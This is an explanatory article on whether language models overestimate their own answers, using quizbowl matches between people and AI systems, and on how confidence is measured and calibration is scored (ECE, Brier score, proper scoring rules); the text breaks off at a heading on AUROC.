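# Do language models overestimate their own answers? Confidence and calibration in competitive question answering

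## What does it mean to overestimate one's own answers, and how does a quiz game reveal it?

A system that answers questions can also report how likely each answer is to be correct. It overestimates its own answers if the chances it reports are higher, on average, than the share of its answers that are correct. Researchers have often found this in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of their evidence comes from quiz games in which players lose points for answering too soon.

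An example comes from a June 2025 tournament in which people and AI systems played on the same teams. A moderator had read only the opening of a question, about "a large-headed man with a multi-colored top hat and pink", when an AI player interrupted and answered Willy Wonka with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports an immediate request to mute the system, which would bar it from interrupting for the rest of the game.

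The team had good reason to be annoyed, but one wrong answer given with 90% confidence does not show that a system is overconfident, because 90% allows for one wrong answer in ten. The tournament's writers had also aimed their questions at known weaknesses of AI systems, so some traps were deliberate. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, a page from the University of Maryland project that ran the event, lists other traps, such as a question about Clara Schumann that AI systems confidently answered with Liszt and Chopin while people often waited. Hand-picked mistakes like these show what overestimation looks like, but finding out how common it is requires defining it and counting cases.

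### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

*Confidence* is the probability that a system or person assigns to its own answer being correct. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct. *Calibration* means that confidence matches accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces* uses the example of a weather model, which is well calibrated if, over many forecasts of a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. *Overconfidence* means that average confidence is higher than accuracy, and *underconfidence* means that it is lower.

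Accuracy and calibration can come apart completely. Take four imaginary players who each answer ten questions:

| Player | Correct answers | Confidence | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 99% on every answer | +19 points |
| B | 3 | 30% on every answer | 0 |
| C | 5 | 50% on every answer | 0 |
| D | 5 | 80% on five answers (four correct), 20% on five (one correct) | 0 |

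Player A knows the most but has the worst calibration. Player B is wrong seven times out of ten but reports 30% confidence, so a listener knows how far to trust B's answers. C and D are equally accurate and both well calibrated, but only D's confidence helps a listener pick out the correct answers. This property is called *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

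Ten answers are enough to illustrate the arithmetic, but too few to tell whether a player is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated player who gives ten unrelated answers, each with 90% confidence, will still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance.

*Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes a quiz competition entry that finished top of the leaderboard using GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. As the clues of a question came in, the model wrote an answer and a probability that the answer was correct, and the system interrupted only if that probability was 90% or more. If the probabilities had been calibrated, at least 90% of the interruptions should have been right. Only 72.5% were, so on the answers the system chose to give, the model's confidence was at least 17.5 percentage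 points above its accuracy. This happened even though the designers had instructed the model to keep its confidence low when a clue contained only isolated numbers. Some of the gap may come from the stopping rule. The system interrupts the first time the probability reaches 90%, so a probability that fluctuates from clue to clue has many chances to reach the threshold by accident.

### How quizbowl works

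The game in all these cases is quizbowl, a team quiz popular in American schools and universities. It has roots in *College Bowl*, a radio programme that first aired in 1953. A match alternates between tossup and bonus questions.

A *tossup* is a paragraph of clues that all point to one answer. A moderator reads it aloud, hardest clue first, and any player on either team may buzz at any word. The moderator then stops reading, and the player must answer at once without consulting teammates. A correct answer earns 10 points. A wrong answer that interrupts the reading loses 5 points and locks the whole team out of the question, while the other team hears the rest and may buzz once. Under QANTA's *Human Rules* for 2026, that second team loses no points for a wrong answer. The team that wins the tossup receives a *bonus*, usually three more questions on a common theme, which teammates may discuss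 before answering. In the 2025 tournament, each part was worth 10 points. QANTA's *Rules Overview* stresses that winning a tossup is the only way to earn a bonus. A rash buzz can therefore hurt a team by far more than 5 points, because the opponents can answer the tossup without competition and then earn up to 30 more points on the bonus.

The timing of an answer is informative because the clues run from obscure to easy. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, give the example of a tossup on *The Magic Flute*. The first clue concerns a librettist who, at the premiere, played a character who asks for a glass of wine as his dying wish. The last describes a Mozart opera named after an enchanted woodwind instrument. A player who answers after the first clue knows that Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the words and played Papageno, while one who answers after the last needs only a passing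 acquaintance with Mozart. Writers also try to make every clue, even the first, fit only one answer, so an early wrong answer can seldom be blamed on an ambiguous question.

A tossup with a real collision in it comes from a set of 243 questions that Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, used for matches between human teams and language models. In paraphrase, it runs as follows:

1. The artist Diemut Strebe cloned a certain feature, using genetic samples from a man's great-great-grandnephew, in reference to an object missing from one of these works.
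2. In one of these works, the Japanese print *Geishas in a Landscape* hangs on a yellow wall behind a man in a fur-brimmed hat.
3. The back of *The Potato Peeler* carries another, which shows a man in a straw hat.
4. One sets a man in a pale suit against a swirling background, and another, dedicated to Gauguin, shows cropped hair and a red beard.
5. For 10 points, a Dutch artist painted what portraits of himself with a bandaged ear?

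The answer is Van Gogh's self-portraits. A player who knows that Strebe's clone was of Van Gogh's ear could buzz during the first clue, but everyone else should have low confidence at that point. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, buzzed in the middle of the second clue, right after the title of the print, and answered "Rodin statues". The guess had some basis, since several of Rodin's figures lack heads or arms, but the rest of the sentence, which mentions a print on a wall, would have made statues very hard to defend. The model lost 5 points. The human team buzzed at the words "a Dutch artist" in the final clue and won 10.

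### What a buzz shows and what it leaves out

An ordinary test collects an answer to every question and marks it right or wrong, so a lucky guess gets the same credit as knowledge. In quizbowl, a player can always stay silent, and often should, so answering shows that the player rated the guess highly enough to stake points on it. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a choice at every word between answering now and waiting for more of the question. One tossup can therefore yield many observations about a player, including whether it held back while its best guess was wrong and how soon it answered once the guess was right.

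The buzz also lets us compare the confidence of people and machines, which is harder to do by other means. Sung and colleagues first asked fifteen players to write down a guess after each clue and say whether they would buzz. One player called this "remarkably hard", and the researchers turned to live matches for their data on human calibration.

Quiz organizers must define what counts as a buzz for a machine. In the *GRACE* matches, a model buzzed when its confidence first passed a fixed level, its *buzz threshold*. The researchers worked out that point beforehand for every question. In the 2025 tournament, each system received the question word by word and returned its best guess along with a decision to buzz or wait.

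Under these definitions, a wrong buzz alone does not prove that a model was overconfident. The score sheet records a buzz the same way whether the model's confidence was 55% or 99%. A model that buzzes early and wrong may have put far too much confidence in its guess, or its designers may have set the threshold for buzzing too low. The second explanation is plausible for *GRACE*, because Sung and colleagues tuned their thresholds on existing questions that were not written to mislead machines, then played the matches on questions that experts had written to do so. They used the raw confidence values to score calibration, which seems right.

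The timing of a buzz also depends on circumstances, so two equally confident players may buzz at different times. A player has reason to buzz early against a quick opponent and to wait against one who is likely to blunder. In the Van Gogh question, the human team could safely wait once GPT-4o was out of contention, so the team's late buzz does not show when the players first recognised the painter.

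A buzz does not always show that a player is confident. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes a practice game in which Watson, the IBM system that played the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, led by $28,000 to $13,500 and $12,800, with one $800 clue left before the final round. A right answer would have guaranteed Watson the win, and a wrong one would have left it no worse off than silence. The best buzz threshold was therefore zero, so Watson should have buzzed however unsure it was of its answer.

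### From Watson to mixed teams

For most of a game, Watson needed a confidence of about 50% to answer. A wrong answer on *Jeopardy!* loses as much money as a right one wins, so answering gains money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. (Quizbowl's milder penalty lowers that point to roughly one-third, by QANTA's estimate.) In a televised match in February 2011, Watson scored 77,147 against 24,000 for Ken Jennings and 21,600 for Brad Rutter, arguably the two best players in the show's history. Even so, Tesauro and colleagues acknowledge that Watson tended to be "slightly overconfident" around 50%, meaning that answers it gave a 50% chance of being right were right a little less than half the time.

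Watson's *Jeopardy!* match was a weaker test of self-knowledge than quizbowl would have been. *Jeopardy!* players may buzz only after the host has finished reading, so among those who know the answer, the fastest to buzz gets to answer. Watson received an electronic signal when the buzzers opened, while its opponents had to watch for a light.

QANTA, short for "question answering is not a trivial activity", took the problem to quizbowl. The system that Rodriguez and colleagues describe has two parts, a guesser that proposes answers and a buzzer that decides when to give one. They separated the two because the neural networks they used as guessers were themselves overconfident: the score of the top guess was often higher than its chance of being right. On a tossup about the clarinet, a simple rule that buzzed whenever this score passed a threshold went off after four words, "This instrument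 plays the", and answered bassoon. A buzzer that had learned from past questions how guesses settle down over time waited until the third sentence and got it right, still well ahead of the first correct human. (People had their own troubles with that one. Their recorded answers include violin, oboe and flute.)

Maryland Today credits QANTA with an edge over people across more than a dozen matches. Its developers report more mixed results. An early version tied with a team of tournament organisers at the national high school championship in 2015 and beat Jennings later that year. It then lost 345–145 at the 2016 championship and won 260–215 at the next one. In late 2018, according to QANTA's *Competitions*, human teams beat the machines in the first round of a tournament in Maryland. People still had a slight edge in 2019, according to *Can AI and People Play Nice?* from TRAILS, a research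 institute to which QANTA's founder, Jordan Boyd-Graber, belongs.

In 2021, Boyd-Graber's students entered a system based on GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. The *GRACE* matches set GPT-4, GPT-4o and a smaller model from the French company Mistral against human teams. According to TRAILS, such systems now outperform even highly skilled people on many measures of raw accuracy, but are often overly confident when wrong. Once a machine answers more accurately than its opponents, finding out when to believe it is more interesting than seeing whether it can win, and in 2025 the organisers put people and machines on the same side.

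Twenty-three experienced players and 16 AI systems took part in that year's two tournaments, on June 14 and 21. The systems were built on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, all since superseded. Each team of up to three people drafted two AI teammates, identified only by nicknames such as Magicarp, and had to work out which ones to trust from how they played. A muted system could no longer buzz, but its teammates still saw its suggestions on bonuses, since a system that is bad at deciding when to answer may still answer many questions correctly.

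QANTA built its 2026 competition around questions that combine text with images. The rules let human players see a system's confidence while the moderator is still reading, and a team may choose to press the buzzer for the machine instead of letting the machine control it.

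## How is a model's confidence in an answer obtained?

A system's designers can compute the confidence shown to players from the probabilities of the words in the answer, ask the model for it, or infer it from how often the model repeats the same answer. These methods can give very different results for the same answer, so a claim that a model is overconfident applies only to the method used.

### Token probabilities

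A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Token-probability confidence* combines the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer.

Suppose a model answers "Willy Wonka" in three tokens, with invented probabilities of 0.60 for "Willy", 0.95 for "Won" and 0.99 for "ka".

| Calculation | Confidence |
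|---|---|
| Product: 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Geometric mean: the cube root of that product | 0.83 |
| Arithmetic mean: (0.60 + 0.95 + 0.99) ÷ 3 | 0.85 |

The product, or joint probability, is the chance that the model writes exactly these tokens. Nearly all the doubt here is about "Willy", since "Wonka" follows almost automatically. The averages are higher than the product because they give the two easy tokens as much weight as the hard one. But the product shrinks with every extra token, so long answers look doubtful. It also covers only one wording. If the model might equally have written "Mr Wonka", the product leaves out that probability, although the answer is the same.

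Programmers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying. Here the sum is −0.511 − 0.051 − 0.010 = −0.572, which converts back to 0.56.

Sung and colleagues describe both kinds of calculation. They define token confidence as the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, but they add up log probabilities to find a model's buzz. The live thresholds were −0.03 for the GPT models and −0.05 for Mistral's. An average of probabilities cannot be negative, so the matches seem to have used the sum. If so, a GPT model buzzed only when the joint probability of its answer was above about 0.97. A three-token answer needs roughly 0.99 on every token to reach that threshold, and the Willy Wonka answer above would fall far below it.

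A joint probability threshold of 0.97 looks very cautious for a game in which a buzz gains points on average once the answer has about a one-third chance of being right. GPT-4o's "Rodin statues" must still have exceeded it. If the threshold was too low, that was only because a joint probability of 0.97 did not mean a 97% chance of being correct.

Token probabilities measure how likely the words are, which depends heavily on the text before them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five small models with downloadable weights and changed only the preceding text. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that length would not matter. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a guess and a probability. Across 20 combinations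 of model and question set, the bare-question score was below accuracy in 18, and the score under the original prompt was above accuracy in all 20. The same model can therefore look underconfident or overconfident about the same answers, depending on the prompt. Kim and Kang recommend the original prompt when a model is scoring its own answer, which seems sensible because the system will use the score in that context.

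### Asking whether the answer is true

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a way around the wording problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and recorded the probability the model gave the token for "true". This probability, called *P(True)*, measures the model's confidence in the answer, whatever the answer's length or phrasing. For example, a model might give the words "Willy Wonka" a joint probability of 0.56 but, when asked whether that answer is true, give "true" a probability of only 0.40.

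The true-or-false check still needs access to token probabilities, which take some care to read because a model may treat variants such as "True" and "TRUE" as different tokens. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds the variants' probabilities together. It also compares the check with averaged and summed token scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using expected calibration error (ECE), roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, ECE was about 13 percentage points with either the average or the sum, and 6 to 8 with the check. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it was 38 points with the average, 58 with the sum and still 32 to 34 with the check.

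A model that has a fact wrong may endorse its own mistake. Its confidence also depends on who the answer is attributed to. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

### Asking for a percentage or a phrase

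The simplest method is to ask the model. Sung and colleagues' prompt requested a short answer and a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that it was right, with no explanation. This *verbalised confidence* can be obtained without access to the model's internals, but the model generates the number as text, just as it generates the answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *ConfTuner* that developers do not explicitly train current models to make the number accurate. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong, so the number gives a listener very little help in judging their answers.

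Stated confidence also changes with details that should not matter, such as wording. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models for their confidence in the same fixed answers, using different wordings of the same question. Confidence moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, enough to move 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. A quizbowl system that buzzes at that threshold would have changed its decision on each of those answers. Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves and found that the correct one received only 0.06 more confidence than another model's plausible mistake. Swapping one accepted form of a correct trivia answer for another moved confidence by 0.11.

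The timing of the confidence question may also matter. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) examined the internal activity of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one of them, the pattern associated with high stated confidence partly matched the pattern associated with accuracy when the model only rated its chances. When the model solved the problem and rated itself in one response, the two patterns pointed in opposite directions. Many prompts, including the one for *GRACE*, ask for both at once. Confidence given before any reasoning can only rate the question, not the particular answer, as *CALIBER* (2026) explains, so asking beforehand is not a straightforward fix.

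A better prompt makes the model consider alternatives, for example by having it divide its confidence into 0.45 for Willy Wonka, 0.20 for Christ and 0.35 for "none of the above". *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this approach on four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with three sets of open-ended questions. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14 points, compared with 23 when the model reasoned to one answer and then rated its confidence in it.

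Researchers can also ask for words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered seven and converted them to equally spaced numbers:

| Phrase | Number |
|---|---|
| very low | 0 |
| low | 0.17 |
| somewhat low | 0.33 |
| medium | 0.50 |
| somewhat high | 0.67 |
| high | 0.83 |
| very high | 1 |

The conversion is partly arbitrary. If a model says "very high" for answers that are right 90% of the time, it counts as 10 points overconfident under this table, though most people would find the wording reasonable. Li and colleagues tested their own verbal scale only for discrimination, because nobody had defined which probabilities the words stood for.

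Studies conflict on whether models are better calibrated when they express confidence in words or in percentages. Wang and Zhang tried four ways of asking, and phrases gave the worst calibration. In chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found phrases better calibrated than percentages for five of six open models, and P(True) better than both for five of six. However, they asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question, so three-quarters of the rated answers were wrong. A model that says "95%" to everything scores far worse on such a test than when it rates only its own best answer.

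### Asking the same question again

A model that picks its tokens partly at random can answer one question several ways. *Self-consistency* uses the share of samples that give the most common answer:

confidence = samples giving the most common answer ÷ all samples

If a model answers "Willy Wonka" in four of five samples and "Christ" in the other, its confidence in "Willy Wonka" is 0.8. This measure is coarse because five samples allow only a few possible scores. Answers that differ only in wording, such as "Van Gogh's self-portraits" and "self-portraits of Vincent van Gogh", should count as the same. Researchers often use a second model to judge this by checking whether each answer implies the other.

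Agreement between repeated samples can give high confidence to a wrong answer when the model makes the same mistake every time. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra samples for each of 100 trivia questions. One of their models got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all the samples supported the wrong answer. The other model had two such cases among eight errors. Repeated sampling also takes more computation. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) puts the extra computation at about ten times that of a single response, and a quizbowl system would have to repeat the sampling at every new clue.

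### Which method works best?

Sung and colleagues scored six models on their quizbowl questions with both stated and token-probability confidence. These are the ECE values, where lower is better:

| Model | Stated | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.68 |

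Asking models to state their confidence worked better for the OpenAI models, while token probabilities worked better for three of the four open ones. Kim and Kang's small open models also did worse with stated confidence, with an average ECE of 0.43 compared with 0.31 for token scores. Stated confidence doesn't necessarily improve with every newer model. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work on models trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, in which stated confidence usually did worse than token probabilities.

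The methods can rank differently on discrimination, which researchers often measure with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence scored 0.70. Token probabilities scored 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt, so which method did better depended on the prompt.

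Agreement among samples can be a slightly weaker signal than stated confidence, and combining the two can work better than using either alone. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that reason at length before answering, on 17 tasks. In mathematics, with eight samples per question, agreement reached an AUROC of 0.79, and the average stated confidence of the samples behind the majority answer reached 0.81. An equal mix of the two signals reached 0.84 with only two samples. The mix also did better than either signal alone in the sciences and humanities, which suggests that the two signals help detect different mistakes.

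Wang and Zhang likewise got better results by averaging stated confidence over five samples. With the plain prompt, ECE fell from 23 points to 12, and AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.81, compared with 0.78 for the best method based on agreement alone. But averaging can also worsen calibration. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time and had an ECE of only 1 point on a single try. Averaging raised its ECE to 11 points, probably because a few stray samples lowered its confidence in correct answers. Li and colleagues averaged three responses from each of three small open models and gained about 2 points at most.

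Smaller studies give mixed results. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence did much better than agreement, with an AUROC of about 0.95 compared with 0.78, but each model gave only eight or nine wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that agreement did slightly better than stated confidence and P(True) on one measure for GPT-4.1-mini, the model used in the winning quiz entry that buzzed at 90%. That test had only 50 hard science questions, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The model also got almost all of 50 competition mathematics problems wrong. The researchers could extract a stated confidence for only three of those problems, and it averaged 0.92.

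### What still works with closed models

Much of this comparison has little practical relevance for anyone using a leading commercial model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has withdrawn token probabilities from its reasoning services, that Anthropic has never offered them, and that Google disabled them for Gemini 3 models. Google had introduced the feature on its Vertex AI service only in July 2025 (Dong, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, 2025). The reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, confirms that the removal is intentional. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are partial exceptions. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes getting token probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off.

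Even when token probabilities are available, those of the final answer can miss uncertainty about which reasoning path the model would take. A model that has reasoned for several pages and concluded "so it must be Willy Wonka" will then write "Willy Wonka" with a probability close to 1, even if its reasoning could easily have led elsewhere. Sampling several complete responses can reveal this uncertainty, but the model must repeat all the reasoning for each one.

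The methods that work across closed models are stated confidence, agreement and mixtures of the two. Outsiders can also train a separate model to predict which answers are right. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) did this with responses from seven models and reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new responses from the same seven. Such a predictor may be very useful for deciding which answers to trust, but it cannot show whether a model overestimates its own answers, because the confidence comes from a different model.

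### Putting people on the same scale

People in a tournament press a buzzer without giving a numerical confidence. The *GRACE* scoring uses a confidence between 0 and 1 for each model guess, but for people it uses only the share of their buzzes so far that were correct. Even in the offline survey, players said only whether they would buzz, so there are no numerical confidences from which to calculate an ECE for the human teams.

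Researchers could ask players for percentages, but a good player may act on a feeling of recognition and still be bad at turning it into a number. They can instead record only when each model buzzes, as in the matches, but the result then depends on each model's threshold. A person who buzzes when 60% sure and a model that buzzes at a joint token probability of 0.97 both count as confident enough, though the two figures measure different things.

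Some comparisons avoid this problem. If one side buzzes more often than the other when its guess is right and less often when its guess is wrong, it is better at telling its right guesses from its wrong ones, because a different threshold alone would move both rates in the same direction.

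## How is calibration scored when confidence and accuracy diverge?

Once every answer has a confidence and a mark of right or wrong, researchers still have to turn the two lists into a score, and their choice of score can decide which system looks better. Take two imaginary systems that each get six of ten questions right:

| System | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 |
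| B | 90% on five | 4 of 5 |
| B | 70% on the other five | 2 of 5 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Model B is overconfident in both its 70% and 90% confidence answers, but the 90% answers are right twice as often as the 70% answers.

### The signed gap

The *signed gap* is average confidence minus accuracy. For A it is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, and for B it is 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20, or 20 points of overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, a gap of +9 points.

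An average like this can hide errors that cancel out. Most of the 11 models were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from an American college entrance test, and overconfident on logic problems from the law school entrance test. In an extreme case, a system C might report 90% confidence on five questions and 30% on five others, and get three right in each group. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 60%, so its signed gap is zero, even though its confidence was off by 30 points in each group.

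A *reliability diagram* shows such errors. Researchers group answers by confidence and plot one point per group, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Under perfect calibration, every point falls on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. A's only point is on the diagonal. B's two points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.4), are both below it. C has one point well below the diagonal and one equally far above it.

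### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each group, or *bin*, researchers take the distance between accuracy and average confidence, ignoring its sign, and weight it by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

B's ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.7| = 0.20. A's is 0, and C's is 0.30.

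ECE has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. If B had reported 70% and 10% instead of 90% and 70%, it would have been underconfident, with the same ECE of 0.20. So the ECE of 0.22 for GPT-4o's stated confidence on quizbowl questions does not by itself show that the model is overconfident.

Comparing ECE with the signed gap shows whether a model's calibration errors all run in the same direction. ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap, and the two are equal only when no bins err in opposite directions. In LifeEval, Michael and colleagues' own test, a model guesses the age at which someone of a given sex and minimum age will die, then states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance comes from American life tables. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 9.8 points and an ECE of 9.8, so its miscalibrated bins were all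 overconfident. GPT-4o had a gap of 5.3 and an ECE of 8.5, so overconfident bins contributed about 6.9 points and underconfident bins about 1.6.

ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins. If they put all of C's answers into one bin, its ECE falls from 0.30 to zero. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use 10 bins of equal width, and Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on correcting the confidence of image and text classifiers, uses 15. The bin edges can also matter, because models tend to report round numbers. In LifeEval, 91% of the confidences from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%. An answer at exactly 90% falls on the boundary between two bins, and papers differ on which bin they put it in.

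Narrow bins avoid cancellation but leave few answers in each, so chance variation can look like miscalibration. Because ECE counts gaps between confidence and accuracy in either direction as error, a perfectly calibrated system that gives ten unrelated answers at 70% confidence will have a measured ECE of about 11 points on average. With 100 answers, the average is still nearly 4 points. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes a variant that sets the boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of answers. This avoids nearly empty bins but does not remove the effect of chance in a small test.

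### What critics say about ECE

Much recent criticism of ECE concerns systems like A. A model that always gives its overall success rate as its confidence is calibrated, so its ECE should be zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) objects to this score on the grounds that ECE cannot distinguish such a model from a calibrated one. The mistake is to treat ECE as a complete account of how well a system judges its answers. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) more sensibly reads ECE together with the Brier score and AUROC, because ECE can be low even when confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

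The measures can disagree sharply. In *JUCAL*'s experiments, one method came second overall on the other measures but was among the worst on ECE. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that high accuracy can also make ECE flattering. A system that is right 97% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of only 3 points, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

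Expected calibration error (ECE), which averages over all confidence levels, may be the wrong measure for quizbowl. A system buzzes only when its confidence is high, so miscalibration near the top of the scale hurts it most. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration error at each confidence level for models filling gaps in proofs. Almost all of the models had their largest errors at the two highest levels. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error of only 0.008 at the top level. Overall ECE does not show where on the scale the errors occur, which matters when setting a buzzing threshold.

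Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, are more concerned that developers seldom report any calibration measure. They checked the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration measures. They also note that ECE needs one confidence and one verdict per answer, which are hard to provide for an essay with many acceptable versions. Quizbowl mostly avoids this problem because its answers are short and a moderator rules on each one.

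### The Brier score and honest reporting

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Each of A's right answers scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each wrong one scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, so A's six right and four wrong answers average 0.24. B scores 0.25.

For comparison, a system that reports 50% confidence on every answer scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy, so B's overconfidence has cancelled out all the benefit of being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A system that always reports 100% scores its error rate, which would be 0.40 here.

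Squaring the difference may look like an arbitrary choice, but the plain difference would encourage overconfidence. Suppose a player has a true 70% chance of being right. These are the average penalties for different reports:

| Reported confidence | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If *r* is the reported confidence, the average squared error is 0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*², which simplifies to 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)². It is lowest when *r* is 0.7, the true chance of a correct answer, and rises with the square of the distance from 0.7. The average absolute error is 0.7(1 − *r*) + 0.3*r* = 0.7 − 0.4*r*, which keeps falling until *r* reaches 1. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that the best report under absolute error is 100% for any true chance above one half and 0% for any chance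 below it.

A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting the true probability gives the best average score, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, but absolute error is not proper, so a developer who picked systems by it would tend to pick those that claim certainty. Absolute error is intuitively appealing, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that improper rules can have this appeal.

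ECE also doesn't reward informative confidence levels. B would have an ECE of zero if it reported 80% and 40%, the accuracies of its two groups, but also if it reported 60% on every answer, which wouldn't distinguish the groups. The Brier score is lower, and therefore better, for the separate confidence levels (0.20) than for the flat 60% (0.24).

### Splitting the Brier score

A single Brier score mixes calibration, discrimination and accuracy. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate them:

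Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- *Reliability* is the average squared distance between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Despite the name, zero is best.
- *Resolution* is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy. It is zero if all groups are right equally often, and higher is better.
- *Uncertainty* is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the score of a system that reports its overall accuracy every time.

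| System | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| B, corrected to 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

B scores worse than A because its miscalibration hurts its score slightly more than its discrimination helps. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the reliability term equals the improvement from replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its group. This correction would improve B's score by 0.05 and leave A's unchanged. Forecasters can correct reliability afterwards, as Zhu and Ebert explain, but no such correction improves resolution. A gave all ten answers the same confidence, which can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so B looks like the better system to build on.

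The corrected score of 0.20 is probably too optimistic because the 80% and 40% come from the same ten answers used to score them. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, this practice exaggerates the benefit of recalibration. A fair test would calculate the correction from one set of questions and score it on another.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends the reliability term as a replacement for ECE that needs no bins. The term avoids bins only if the same confidence values recur often, as B's do. When a model gives values such as 0.713 and 0.728, each perhaps only once, researchers must group them to measure accuracy. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that this grouping often means altering the raw data and that the resulting components are biased estimates. The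 total Brier score avoids these problems because it needs no grouping.

### AUROC

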